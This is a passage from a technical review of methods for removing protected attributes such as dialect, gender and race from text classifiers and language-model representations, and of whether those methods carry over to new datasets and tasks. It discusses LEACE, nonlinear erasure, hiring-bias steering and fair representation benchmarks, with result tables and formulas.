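Suppose a classifier gives "I am a Muslim" a hate score of 0.7, and the score falls to 0.2 without "Muslim". With α at 0.03, the penalty is 0.03 × 0.5², or 0.0075. If deleting the word made no difference, the penalty would be zero. Jin and colleagues used a list of 25 words for groups. The method discourages the classifier from relying on these words, but the representation can still encode their presence, so this is not removal in the sense used for adversarial training and projection.

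The table gives the F1 score for detecting hate speech in the second dataset and the percentage of 12,500 harmless *New York Times* sentences that the classifier did not label as hate speech. Each of these sentences mentions one of the groups.

| Second dataset | Training | F1 | Harmless news sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Direct, no penalty | 49.6 | 72.1% |
| Gab | Direct, with penalty | 43.4 | 81.2% |
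| Gab | Transfer from Stormfront, no penalty | 47.8 | 66.7% |
| Gab | Transfer from Stormfront, penalty there | 49.9 | 75.3% |
| Stormfront | Direct, no penalty | 53.7 | 73.1% |
| Stormfront | Direct, with penalty | 51.5 | 83.7% |
| Stormfront | Transfer from Gab, no penalty | 55.8 | 77.0% |
| Stormfront | Transfer from Gab, penalty there | 56.4 | 81.2% |

In both directions, a penalty in the first stage gave the highest F1 and made the classifier accept more harmless sentences than direct training without a penalty. This seems to fit the transfer argument, which predicts better performance on a new dataset as well as less bias, but plain transfer also gave 2.1 of the 2.7 points of F1 improvement on Stormfront. On Gab, plain transfer lowered F1, and transfer with the penalty raised it only 0.3 points above direct training. The results for news sentences also varied widely between runs, with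 standard deviations on Gab of 7.3 points for direct training and 4.8 for the transferred penalty.

Jin and colleagues suggest why the penalty's effect survives fine-tuning. They measured how strongly predictions depended on the group words, and how much a small change in the encoder's weights would alter that dependence. Training with the penalty reduced both, so ordinary fine-tuning was less likely to make the classifier rely on those words again. They analyzed the word penalty this way, but not the adversary.

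### Freezing the encoder

If the benefit is in the representation, keeping the encoder fixed should preserve it. Jin and colleagues tested this by freezing the encoder after removal and training only a new final layer on the second dataset. For dialect, the results were much worse than with full fine-tuning:

| Encoder after removal on the Founta tweets | Accuracy on Davidson tweets | Harmless AAE tweets accepted |
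|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuned, with a penalty for changing it | 91.4% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned freely | 91.6% | 80.0% |

With the frozen encoder, the classifier flagged about 35% of the harmless AAE tweets, compared with 21% after direct training without dialect removal. The representation alone therefore did not make a new classifier fair. The first stage was a useful starting point for further training, but this does not show that anyone can safely reuse an encoder with dialect removed.

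Jin and colleagues suggest that freezing the encoder leaves only a simple linear layer to train, which may have to rely on misleading clues. In the Davidson tweets, any trace of AAE left in the representation strongly predicts the toxic label, and Elazar and Goldberg found that gradient reversal often leaves such traces. A probe on the frozen encoder could have tested this explanation, but Jin and colleagues report only the classifiers' performance.

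Jin and colleagues also left out an important control, a frozen encoder from plain transfer. Every encoder they froze had gone through removal or the word penalty. If a frozen plain-transfer encoder had accepted only 55% of harmless AAE tweets, removal would have improved the representation a good deal, even though freezing is a bad idea in general, but if it had accepted 75%, removal would have made the representation worse. The experiment shows that freezing hurt this classifier, but not whether removal improved the representation or made it worse.

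Freezing the encoder improved the handling of group mentions in one direction of transfer and worsened it in the other. When Jin and colleagues moved the encoder from Stormfront to Gab, the frozen version accepted 84.5% of the harmless news sentences, compared with 75.3% after fine-tuning, but F1 fell from 49.9 to 45.4. From Gab to Stormfront, freezing reduced the share accepted from 81.2% to 64.6%, and F1 fell from 56.4 to 47.3. The frozen encoder performed worse on the task itself in all three transfers.

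### How much of the bias comes from the fine-tuning data

Jin and colleagues debiased a model while it was learning to detect abuse. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that debiasing earlier, in the general-purpose language model from which many classifiers are made, has little effect after fine-tuning.

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The other was to predict whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, and they examined errors on comments containing any of 50 terms for groups of people. Before fine-tuning, they either added random noise to the model's word vectors or replaced the model with an untrained version. For biographies, they also report results with a projection method that removes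 gender from the word vectors.

The projection reduced the model's own association between pronouns and occupations, as intended, but hardly changed the errors after fine-tuning. Surgeons described as "he" were still classified correctly 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she". With the projection at 50 times its usual strength, the pattern of errors across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with that of the unaltered model.

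Steed and colleagues then ran a regression to compare two possible sources of bias:

log(bias after fine-tuning) = constant + β₁ × bias before fine-tuning + β₂ × bias in the fine-tuning data + controls

For occupations, bias in the data was measured as the share of biographies that used "she". A 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio between the classifier's success rates for women and men. Reducing the original model's bias by as much as the projection did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. For toxicity, the associations with data bias and model bias were closer in size. A 10% increase in how often a group's mentions were toxic in the data was associated with a 6.3% increase in false positives, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the original model's bias with a 3.7% increase.

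These are correlations. Steed and colleagues could not reduce the bias just by changing the proportions in the data. Balancing "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation had almost no effect, and deleting comments that mentioned groups helped only if the model had not been pre-trained. The pre-trained model labeled the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect it would do so even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data, because people often use it as an insult online. Pre-training therefore matters, even though their changes to the pre-trained model made little difference.

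Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT and again found that the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than the original model did. They also used BERT's vectors to find common words in the biographies that were close to "he" or "she", and deleted the top 75 instead of only pronouns. For the pre-trained model, this reduced the gap between women and men in every occupation.

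This method removes information from the text instead of from the representation, much like the masking of country names that worked as well as an adversary in the native language experiment. It did not carry over to toxicity detection, where deleting terms for groups from the comments again reduced bias only in a model without pre-training. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

Neither paper directly contradicts Jin and colleagues. Steed and colleagues say their results tend to support Jin's method, because both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier. Jin's first stage used labeled examples of abuse and taught the model not to rely on dialect or group words to detect it, whereas removing a gender direction from word vectors doesn't teach the model how to classify comments. Steed and colleagues did not test dialect and warn that their conclusions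 may not apply to it.

But if the fine-tuning data matter most, they also limit how much removal before fine-tuning can help. Fine-tuning on tweets like Davidson's gives the model thousands of examples in which annotators treated dialect as a sign of abuse, so an encoder that starts without this association can learn it again. This may be why removal helped so little on the Davidson tweets.

The conclusions about fine-tuning may not hold for models adapted by prompting, which leaves their weights unchanged. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* contrasts its findings for prompted models such as Mistral with the earlier finding that a model's original bias has little effect after fine-tuning.

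### Carrying over the attribute predictor

Another approach is to train a predictor of the protected attribute on one dataset and use it to train a fair classifier on another. This helps when the second dataset has labels for the task but not for the attribute. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) does this for gender and occupation, using the same kind of biographies as Steed and colleagues.

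They first train a small network to predict gender, then freeze it. For each biography, this network produces a vector, and so does the network that predicts the occupation. Training minimizes:

occupation loss + β × dependence between the two vectors

A third network estimates the dependence by comparing real pairs, in which both vectors come from the same biography, with shuffled pairs, in which they come from different ones. Real and shuffled pairs look alike if the two vectors are independent, but the third network can distinguish them if the occupation vector contains the same information as the gender vector. In that case, training changes the occupation network to reduce the dependence.

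The guarantee depends on how accurate the gender predictor is. Leteno and colleagues prove that:

dependence of the output on true gender ≤ dependence on predicted gender + constant × predictor's error rate

When the predictor comes from another dataset, an upper limit replaces its error rate. This limit grows with the predictor's error on the original dataset and with the difference between the two datasets. Using it assumes that the same text would indicate gender equally well in both.

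They tried several sources for the gender predictor. The fairness score in the table is 100 when the classifier recognises each occupation equally well for women and men. The last column shows how often a probe identified gender from the occupation network's representation.

| Training data for the gender predictor | Predictor's accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Fairness | Gender identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
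| None (ordinary classifier) | – | 82.3% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0% | 82.4% | 89.0 | 96.5% |
| Artificial sentences | 98.1% | 82.2% | 88.9 | 97.5% |
| Generated descriptions of people | 98.4% | 82.4% | 88.9 | 96.4% |
| The same descriptions without gendered words | 75.3% | 82.5% | 86.8 | 97.1% |
| The same, adapted to the biographies | 98.0% | 82.4% | 88.7 | 96.7% |

A predictor trained on other texts worked almost as well as one trained on the biographies, and occupation accuracy stayed about the same. When Leteno and colleagues deleted the most obvious gendered words from the generated descriptions, the predictor became much less accurate on the biographies and fairness improved less. They solved most of this problem by adapting the predictor, training it to produce similar vectors for the descriptions and for unlabeled biographies. This is close to how Ganin and Lempitsky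 originally used a second classifier.

The method makes predictions fairer but leaves gender in the representation, where a probe still identified it about 97% of the time. Raising β from 1 to 100 hid gender better, lowering the probe's accuracy from 96.7% to 77.7%, but occupation accuracy also fell from 82.4% to 81.2% and fairness from 89.0 to 87.9. If Leteno and colleagues had chosen the model with the least leakage, they would have picked a less accurate and less fair one.

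They also used the method to predict the sentiment of tweets, with dialect (AAE or Standard American English) as the protected attribute. Fairness rose from 61.2 to 91.4 and accuracy from 72.3% to 75.2%, but a probe identified the dialect almost as often as before (86.9% against 87.9%). This was an in-domain test, because the dialect predictor came from the same collection, so the gain in accuracy suggests either that the baseline was poorly trained or that dialect and sentiment were linked differently in the training and test tweets.

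Leteno and colleagues did not test toxicity, and they did not apply a dialect predictor to new data because they had no second dataset with suitable labels. Xia's and Jin's teams had in effect already applied one to new data when they used an existing dialect model to label tweets from the abuse datasets. Jin and colleagues describe that model's output as noisy, and the more often such a predictor is wrong, the weaker Leteno and colleagues' guarantee is for the true attribute.

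## Removing attributes from the embeddings of language models

Jin and colleagues hid dialect while fine-tuning an encoder, which required labeled examples of abuse. Many developers never train the encoder. They run each text once through a language model that someone else has trained and store the resulting vector, usually called an *embedding*. They then use the embeddings for search, clustering or classification. An embedding is a representation in the sense used so far.

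Ravfogel and colleagues' repeated projection can remove an attribute from stored embeddings, but each round deletes another direction and everything else it encodes. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated projections with a single formula and proved that it makes the smallest linear edit that hides the attribute from every linear classifier.

### The smallest linear edit

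A linear probe gives each text a score, w·x + b, where x is the embedding and w and b are learned. Its loss is normally *convex*, meaning that the average loss over a group of texts is at least as high as the loss at the group's average score, which is the score of its mean embedding. If women's and men's texts have the same mean embedding, they also have the same average score, and giving every text that score would do at least as well as the probe. No linear probe can then predict gender better than a constant guess. If the means differ, a probe can always do slightly better than a constant guess by leaning towards "woman" in the direction of the women's mean. Gender is therefore hidden from linear probes exactly when the two means are equal.

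Many edits do that, including replacing every embedding with zeros. LEACE (short for "least-squares concept erasure") is the one that moves the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. Let d be the women's mean minus the men's, μ the overall mean, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. A linear edit subtracts M(x − μ) from x for some matrix M. The means become equal only if Md = d, and the average squared distance moved is the trace of MΣMᵀ. Minimizing that distance under that condition gives:

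x′ = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] ÷ [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

The first bracket is proportional to the best linear prediction of gender from the embedding. LEACE moves each embedding along the line between the two means, and moves it further when the text more strongly resembles one group.

The general formula also covers attributes with more than two categories:

x′ = μ + P(x − μ), where P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺W

Here Σ_XC is the covariance between the embedding and the categories, W is Σ to the power −½, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. Multiplying by W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. The middle part projects out the directions correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

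Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, and the two group means differ in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The point (1, 0) has a component of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 along this direction. Removing that component gives (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). This is ordinary projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a direction inside a language model is a special case of LEACE under these same conditions.

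Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. If the second coordinate had a variance of 4 instead of 1, ordinary projection would still make the means equal, but it would move the embeddings by an average squared distance of 2.92. LEACE would move them by only 1.92, because it relies less on the noisier coordinate when estimating each text's gender.

### What a linear edit leaves behind

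Equal means are a much weaker condition than marginal independence. Take the earlier example in which a review's first coordinate is 1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative, and its second is 2 for women and −2 for men. Suppose again that 80% of women's reviews and 20% of men's are positive. LEACE then makes these changes:

| Review | Share of the group's reviews | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
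| Woman, positive | 80% | (1, 2) | (0.4, 0) |
| Woman, negative | 20% | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Man, positive | 20% | (1, −2) | (1.6, 0) |
| Man, negative | 80% | (−1, −2) | (−0.4, 0) |

Both groups now have a mean of zero, and the sentiment information remains because every positive review is still above zero. But a nonlinear probe could learn the four values and identify gender every time. Even a threshold at zero would identify it 80% of the time. This is possible because the guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. A probe trained in the usual way, by logistic regression, would find no better rule than giving every review the same prediction.

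The guarantee also depends on the data used to fit the edit. If half of each group's reviews on a new website were positive, the same edit would leave the women's mean at −0.6 and the men's at 0.6, and a linear probe could detect gender again. An eraser that works perfectly on one corpus may therefore fail on another, even when the texts look the same.

### Erasing source and language from documents

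Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tested LEACE on new data. They erased a document's source or language, neither of which is a protected attribute, because an embedding may reflect the kind of document more than its subject. In a collection of senators' tweets and bill summaries, for example, a search or clustering program may then group tweets with other tweets instead of with bill summaries on the same subject.

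They used ten embedding models. In one set of tests, they clustered newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that shared a list of 21 policy topics, and measured how close each cluster came to containing a single topic. This score, called purity, rose for all ten models on the combined bills and newspapers. For GIST-small, it rose from 0.380 to 0.549. Some other gains were negligible, such as E5-small's rise from 0.289 to 0.290 on executive orders and newspapers.

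In the other set, the program received one document and had to find its counterpart from a different source or in a different language. The table shows how often its first choice was correct.

| Documents | Model | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, German and Italian | E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Swiss court summaries, German and Italian | MiniLM | 0.3% | 2.3% |
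| Swiss court summaries, French and Italian | E5-large | 83.1% | 98.3% |
| US Supreme Court summaries, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-large | 20.9% | 38.1% |
| US Supreme Court summaries, LexisNexis and Oyez | GIST-large | 78.7% | 83.4% |

The first row shows the largest rise in first-choice accuracy on any of the court summaries, and is the result highlighted in the study's introduction. MiniLM gained little on the same documents, probably because its embeddings captured little of what the German and Italian texts were about, and erasing language can't add that missing content.

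Two features of these tests favoured erasure. The Swiss summaries describe the same court decisions in each language, so language and subject were almost unrelated, and erasing language removed little information about subject. Also, a search program compares embeddings by their similarity, which depends on every direction, including those that encode language. A trained classifier has a final layer that could learn to ignore language, but a search program doesn't, so the gains don't show that a classifier would benefit as much.

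Erasure helped most where the unwanted attribute dominated the embeddings. Fan and colleagues measured how much of the embeddings' variation lay along the most variable direction. For the German and French summaries, this direction separated the two languages almost exactly. Across datasets, the share of variation along the top direction correlated with the percentage improvement in search at 0.79.

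So far they had fitted each eraser on the same documents that they then searched, so these tests were in-domain, even though they fitted the erasers without information about which documents matched. For the out-of-domain tests, they took one eraser fitted on bills and newspapers and another fitted on the LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries, and applied both, unchanged, to two models' embeddings of standard benchmark texts. The benchmarks covered legal search, news search and judging how similar two sentences are.

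Fan and colleagues tested whether erasure does hidden damage and found none. Average search scores did not fall, and most similarity scores stayed the same or rose negligibly. But the erasers brought almost no benefit either. The team had expected the legal eraser to improve legal search, but it did so on only one task, where the score rose from 0.197 to 0.218. We would expect this from the formula, because each eraser deletes a single direction out of hundreds, and a benchmark that does not mix court databases with Wikipedia has little variation along that direction to correct.

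The result is therefore good evidence that linear erasure is safe to apply to new texts, but weak evidence that it improves performance on them. In one exception, erasing the source did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had contributed only a few articles. Fan and colleagues cite another exception, a 2024 study in which erasing language with LEACE gave mixed results when short queries had to match long documents.

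### Gender and occupation in biographies

Gender and occupation are much harder to separate than language and subject. The standard test is the occupation task that Steed and colleagues used, which contains about 400,000 online biographies. Most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, so the embedding of a biography reveals gender partly through the occupation.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT embeddings. For each occupation, they measured the gap between how often a classifier correctly identified women and men in it, then combined these gaps into one measure of fairness. With an existing occupation classifier, erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. The new classifier evidently treated the groups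 differently in other ways, although no linear probe could detect gender. This matters for encoder transfer because developers always train a new classifier.

Nonlinear methods try to remove what LEACE leaves behind. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, train a small neural network to rewrite the embeddings. Their method uses a formula for the number of bits needed to store each vector to a given precision ε:

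R = ½ log₂ det(I + d/(nε²) × ZᵀZ)

Z is a table of n vectors with d coordinates each. If women's vectors all lie close together, a few bits are enough to tell them apart. The network maximizes the bits needed within each gender plus the bits needed for all the vectors together, and neither term uses occupation. The first term spreads out vectors from the same gender until the two genders overlap, and the second makes the network less likely to collapse all the vectors to one point.

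Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extend the projection loop to probes that draw curved boundaries. They train a small neural network f to predict gender, then move each embedding to the point where, by a linear approximation, the network is undecided:

x′ = x − f(x) × ∇f(x) ÷ ‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the network's score rises fastest. For a linear probe with weights (0.6, 0.8), removing the component along this direction moves (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), as before. With a curved boundary, the direction differs from text to text. A new network is then trained on the edited embeddings, and the process repeats.

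Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, return to a single projection but delete many more directions. They search for the projection that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy between women's and men's embeddings, the same distance Veitch and colleagues used as a penalty on predictions. In their best version, they apply a form of LEACE first. Developers choose how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more information.

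The table shows results for BERT embeddings. Every row uses a nonlinear probe to predict gender, and always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time. The three papers prepared the data slightly differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Removal method | Reported by | Occupation accuracy, before | Occupation accuracy, after | Gender identified, before | Gender identified, after |
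|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated linear projection | Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | 80.9% | 77.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Rate-distortion | Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | 80.9% | 55.8% | 99.6% | 55.6% |
| Gradient-based projection | Iskander and colleagues | 79.9% | 78.8% | 99.3% | 69.7% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 80.0% | 65.5% | 99.4% | 55.9% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 80.0% | 54.1% | 99.4% | 54.1% |

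The rate-distortion method brought gender prediction close to chance but lowered occupation accuracy by 25 points. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute this loss to the correlation between gender and occupation, citing Zhao and Gordon's limit on accuracy when group and label are linked. That can't be the whole explanation, because Saillenfest and Lemberger's density matching hid gender from a probe about as well and kept occupation accuracy nearly ten points higher. They suggest that a neural network that rewrites embeddings can also damage unrelated information. However, the rate-distortion method hid gender better than density matching on a second measure, which tracks how hard it is to train a probe to predict gender.

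Gradient-based projection kept almost all the occupation accuracy and narrowed the fairness gap from 15.6 to 9.9 points, but a probe could still identify gender about 70% of the time. No method in the table reduced gender prediction to near chance while keeping accuracy close to the original.

Experiments on tweets labeled by dialect give clearer evidence that much of the loss in task accuracy comes from correlation between the protected attribute and the task label. When Saillenfest and Lemberger ran the rate-distortion method on tweets with balanced combinations of dialect and sentiment, a probe's accuracy on dialect fell from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi varied the link between dialect and sentiment. In the table, a link of 80% means that African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the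 sad ones.

| Link | Sentiment accuracy, no removal | Sentiment accuracy, removal | Dialect identified after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (none) | 75.5% | 74.8% | 54.2% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 74.4% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| 80% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 52.1% |

Removal lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when the link was weakest and by 8.4 points when it was strongest. The accuracies in the second column fell as the link grew stronger, which suggests that the test tweets were probably balanced. If they had had the same link as the training tweets, dialect would have been a useful clue and accuracy should have risen, as it did for Elazar and Goldberg. If the test tweets were balanced, the link changed between training and testing. Removal should help in that situation, but it made the classifier less accurate. It did make the classifier fairer, reducing the gap between the groups' success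 rates from 0.41 to 0.14 at the strongest link.

A likely reason is that all three nonlinear methods enforce marginal independence without using the correct label, which discards sentiment or occupation along with the attribute. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also tried a version that trains BERT to predict occupation while hiding gender. It kept an F1 score of 99.9 but removed little information about gender, since the probe's advantage over guessing fell only from 8.3 points to 7.4. That F1 score is hard to reconcile with the 85.2% accuracy that Iskander and colleagues got from a fine-tuned BERT on the same task.

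None of these three papers applies a removal fitted on one dataset to another. Each evaluates its method on more than one dataset, but fits and tests the removal on separate parts of the same dataset. Iskander and colleagues mention adapting models to new domains only as a possible use.

Newer methods use the same benchmarks. *MUtE* (2026) compares its erasure method with LEACE, the rate-distortion method and density matching on the biographies and other text embeddings. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress each embedding and a decoder to rebuild it. The decoder also receives the person's gender. The compressed vector therefore has no need to contain gender, but it must contain everything else, and a penalty pushes it towards independence from gender:

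loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the compressed vector and gender

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, no other vector computed from the embedding can be independent of gender and retain more information. On the biographies, they report a better trade-off than earlier methods. The proof relies on the assumption that everything else in the text is independent of gender, but occupation is not. They acknowledge that when gender overlaps with the other information, it is impossible to erase the first completely and preserve the second completely. In their simulations, small departures from independence did only small damage.

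### Race and gender directions in hiring decisions

The best evidence that removal can carry over to a new setting comes from editing a language model's internal vectors while it makes a decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job applicants. They changed only the names on real information technology résumés, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a black or white candidate, or a man or a woman.

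With a simple prompt that included an instruction against bias, the open models tested showed a racial gap in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture brought the bias back. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of black candidates, despite the same instruction.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender in a different dataset, a set of short artificial scenarios about hiring, credit and other decisions. At each layer of the model, they took the difference between the two groups' mean vectors, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u, and let b be the midpoint between the two groups along it. During the hiring task, they changed every internal vector v, at every word and every layer:

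v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

With u = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0.5, the point (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.08), because its component along u is 0.6 and the edit removes only the 0.1 above the midpoint b. Setting b to zero, which deletes the whole component, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit is simpler than LEACE but lacks its guarantee. After the division by standard deviations, u is generally no longer parallel to the difference between the means, so a linear probe might still detect race.

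The edit nevertheless worked on the new data. Across the four open models and all the prompts, the gap was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. When résumés had no name but listed membership of an alumni network, the unedited models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this preference too, although Karvonen and Marks had derived its direction from explicit signals such as names. This suggests that the models represented race in a fairly general way, unlike the encoders whose age and gender probes failed on other texts in Barrett and colleagues' tests.

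The method lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. These models are now old. The method also needs access to a model's internal vectors, so outsiders can't apply it to closed commercial systems.

This was a successful test of fairness transfer, but it could not show whether removing protected attributes makes decisions more accurate, because nobody knew which applicants deserved an interview.

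Nguyen and Tan (2025) got less encouraging results from a similar experiment in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications. They searched for a set of directions in the model's internal vector that captured the effect of an applicant's name. Copying the part of the vector along these directions from one applicant to another should change the decision as if the two had swapped names. They then replaced that part with its average over many applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57% on the tasks used to find the directions.

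Directions found with admissions prompts also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring. But the method could fail when the admissions prompt was reworded or stated the applicant's race outright, and the directions transferred even less well in LLaMA. Nguyen and Tan conclude that a universal representation of race "remains elusive".

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and averaged over 116 varied scenarios, and the averaging would tend to cancel out anything specific to one prompt. Nguyen and Tan fitted 500 directions for Gemma, which makes it much easier to capture quirks of a single template, and they edited the vector at one point in the model instead of throughout. Neither team varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

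## Debiased representations reused for new prediction tasks

An organisation that could permanently remove a protected attribute from its representations could share them with anyone, for any purpose, without checking each classifier built on them. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on tables of census and health records, not on text. In most of the tests, the task changes but the population stays the same. For example, an encoder learns from one group of patients, and a new classifier then predicts a different fact about similar patients. These tests measure encoder transfer and fairness transfer. They provide little evidence about how a classifier performs on a new dataset, but they show what other information a representation can lose when an attribute is removed.

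### A guarantee for users with unknown goals

Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells representations to other companies. Some buyers care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. The owner trains an encoder to minimize:

α × task loss + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's score

The reconstruction error measures how badly a decoder rebuilds the original record from the representation and the person's group, as in Simai and colleagues' later method. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is:

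share of group 0 identified correctly + share of group 1 identified correctly − 1

Suppose the best possible adversary identifies 60% of older patients and 55% of younger ones. Its score is 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15, so the two groups' shares of positive predictions can differ by at most 15 percentage points for any classifier built on the representation. For equalized odds, the adversary's scores for the two labels together limit the gaps in error rates.

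The score weights both groups equally, which matters when one of them is small. In an example from the paper, one group makes up 95% of the population and the representation is a single digit, which is 1 for 3% of the large group and 40% of the small one. An adversary trained with the usual loss always predicts the large group, because most people belong to it even among those with a 1. Its score is therefore zero, although a classifier that copied the digit would have a gap of 37 points between the groups.

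The demographic parity guarantee holds for any later task on the same population, because demographic parity doesn't depend on the correct labels. The equalized odds guarantee holds only for the label given to the adversary. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove that no method can remove these limits. If a representation lets classifiers give different people different answers, some classifier built on it will violate demographic parity on some population. For example, if one group's applicants at a bank branch have unusually high incomes, a classifier that uses income will approve a larger share of them. The paper also proves that, unless the groups have equal base rates, no representation can both allow accurate predictions on two different tasks and guarantee equalized odds for both.

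### Ten kinds of insurance claim

Madras and colleagues tested debiased representations on new tasks using the records of over 60,000 patients, with age (split at 70) as the protected attribute. They first trained an encoder to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero. They then froze the encoder and trained a small network on top of it for each of ten new tasks, such as predicting whether a patient had filed a claim for a neurological condition.

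For this experiment they set β to 1, because otherwise the adversary would "stamp out any information not relevant to the label". They also set α to 0, which worked better in practice. The encoder therefore never learned to predict the Charlson index, although the adversary still received it as the label for equalized odds.

The table shows the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between older and younger patients. Lower values are fairer. The averages come from the paper's results for the ten tasks.

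| Encoder | Average of ten tasks | Neurological claims | Skin and autoimmune claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (classifier trained on the full records) | 0.261 | 0.419 | 0.324 |
| Trained on the Charlson index, no removal | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.125 |
| Same, with a fairness penalty on predictions | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.205 |
| Adversary sees only the predictions | 0.249 | 0.450 | 0.315 |
| Adversary sees the representation | 0.158 | 0.199 | 0.155 |

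The last encoder was the fairest on seven of the ten tasks, and its classifiers were only slightly less accurate than the others. Madras and colleagues report an average improvement over the first row of about 20%, but the figures in their table give about 40%. Making the predictions fair on the original task hardly improved fairness on the new ones, so the adversary does seem to need access to the representation.

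This is good evidence that fairness transfers, although no guarantee covers it, since the adversary was not trained on the ten new labels. The adversary's contribution is less clear because none of the comparison encoders learned only to rebuild the records without an adversary. That control would have separated the effects of removal and reconstruction. The representations also contained little information about age to remove. A probe identified the patient's age group 78.7% of the time without removal and 76.1% with it, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

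### Collapse onto the training task

Many later methods leave out reconstruction and train the encoder on one task label, and researchers then often judge the representation on that same task. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) argues that this defeats the purpose of a reusable representation.

Suppose a classifier built on some representation predicts whether people earn over $50,000, and we replace each person's vector with a single digit, the classifier's prediction. A new classifier can copy the digit and get exactly the same accuracy and fairness, so measuring those on this task can't distinguish the rich representation from the digit. The digit also makes it easier to check that no classifier built on it is too unfair, because only four are possible (copy it, reverse it, always predict yes, always predict no). The digit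 is an excellent representation by the usual standard, but nobody could use it to predict anything unrelated to income.

To detect this, Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark called TransFair, which has one training task and four new tasks on each of two datasets. The first dataset covers 183,896 working people in California. Its protected attribute is sex, and the training task is to predict whether a person's income is over $50,000. The second dataset has 218,415 health records. Its protected attribute is age, split at 60, and the training task is to predict the Charlson index.

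In the table below, "agreement" is the percentage of people with the same yes-or-no answer on the new task and the training task. Unrelated tasks agree about half the time. The last column is the best accuracy possible if a representation contained only the correct answer to the training task. It can be calculated from the other figures because the classifier can only copy that answer, reverse it or always give the new task's most common answer.

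| New task | Agreement | Accuracy from full records | Most common answer | Best from training answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 86.3% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| Income over $30,000 | 81.0% | 80.1% | 54.7% | 81.0% |
| Commuting time | 59.3% | 72.7% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Weeks worked | 54.5% | 82.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Metabolic claims | 70.3% | 78.4% | 65.1% | 70.3% |
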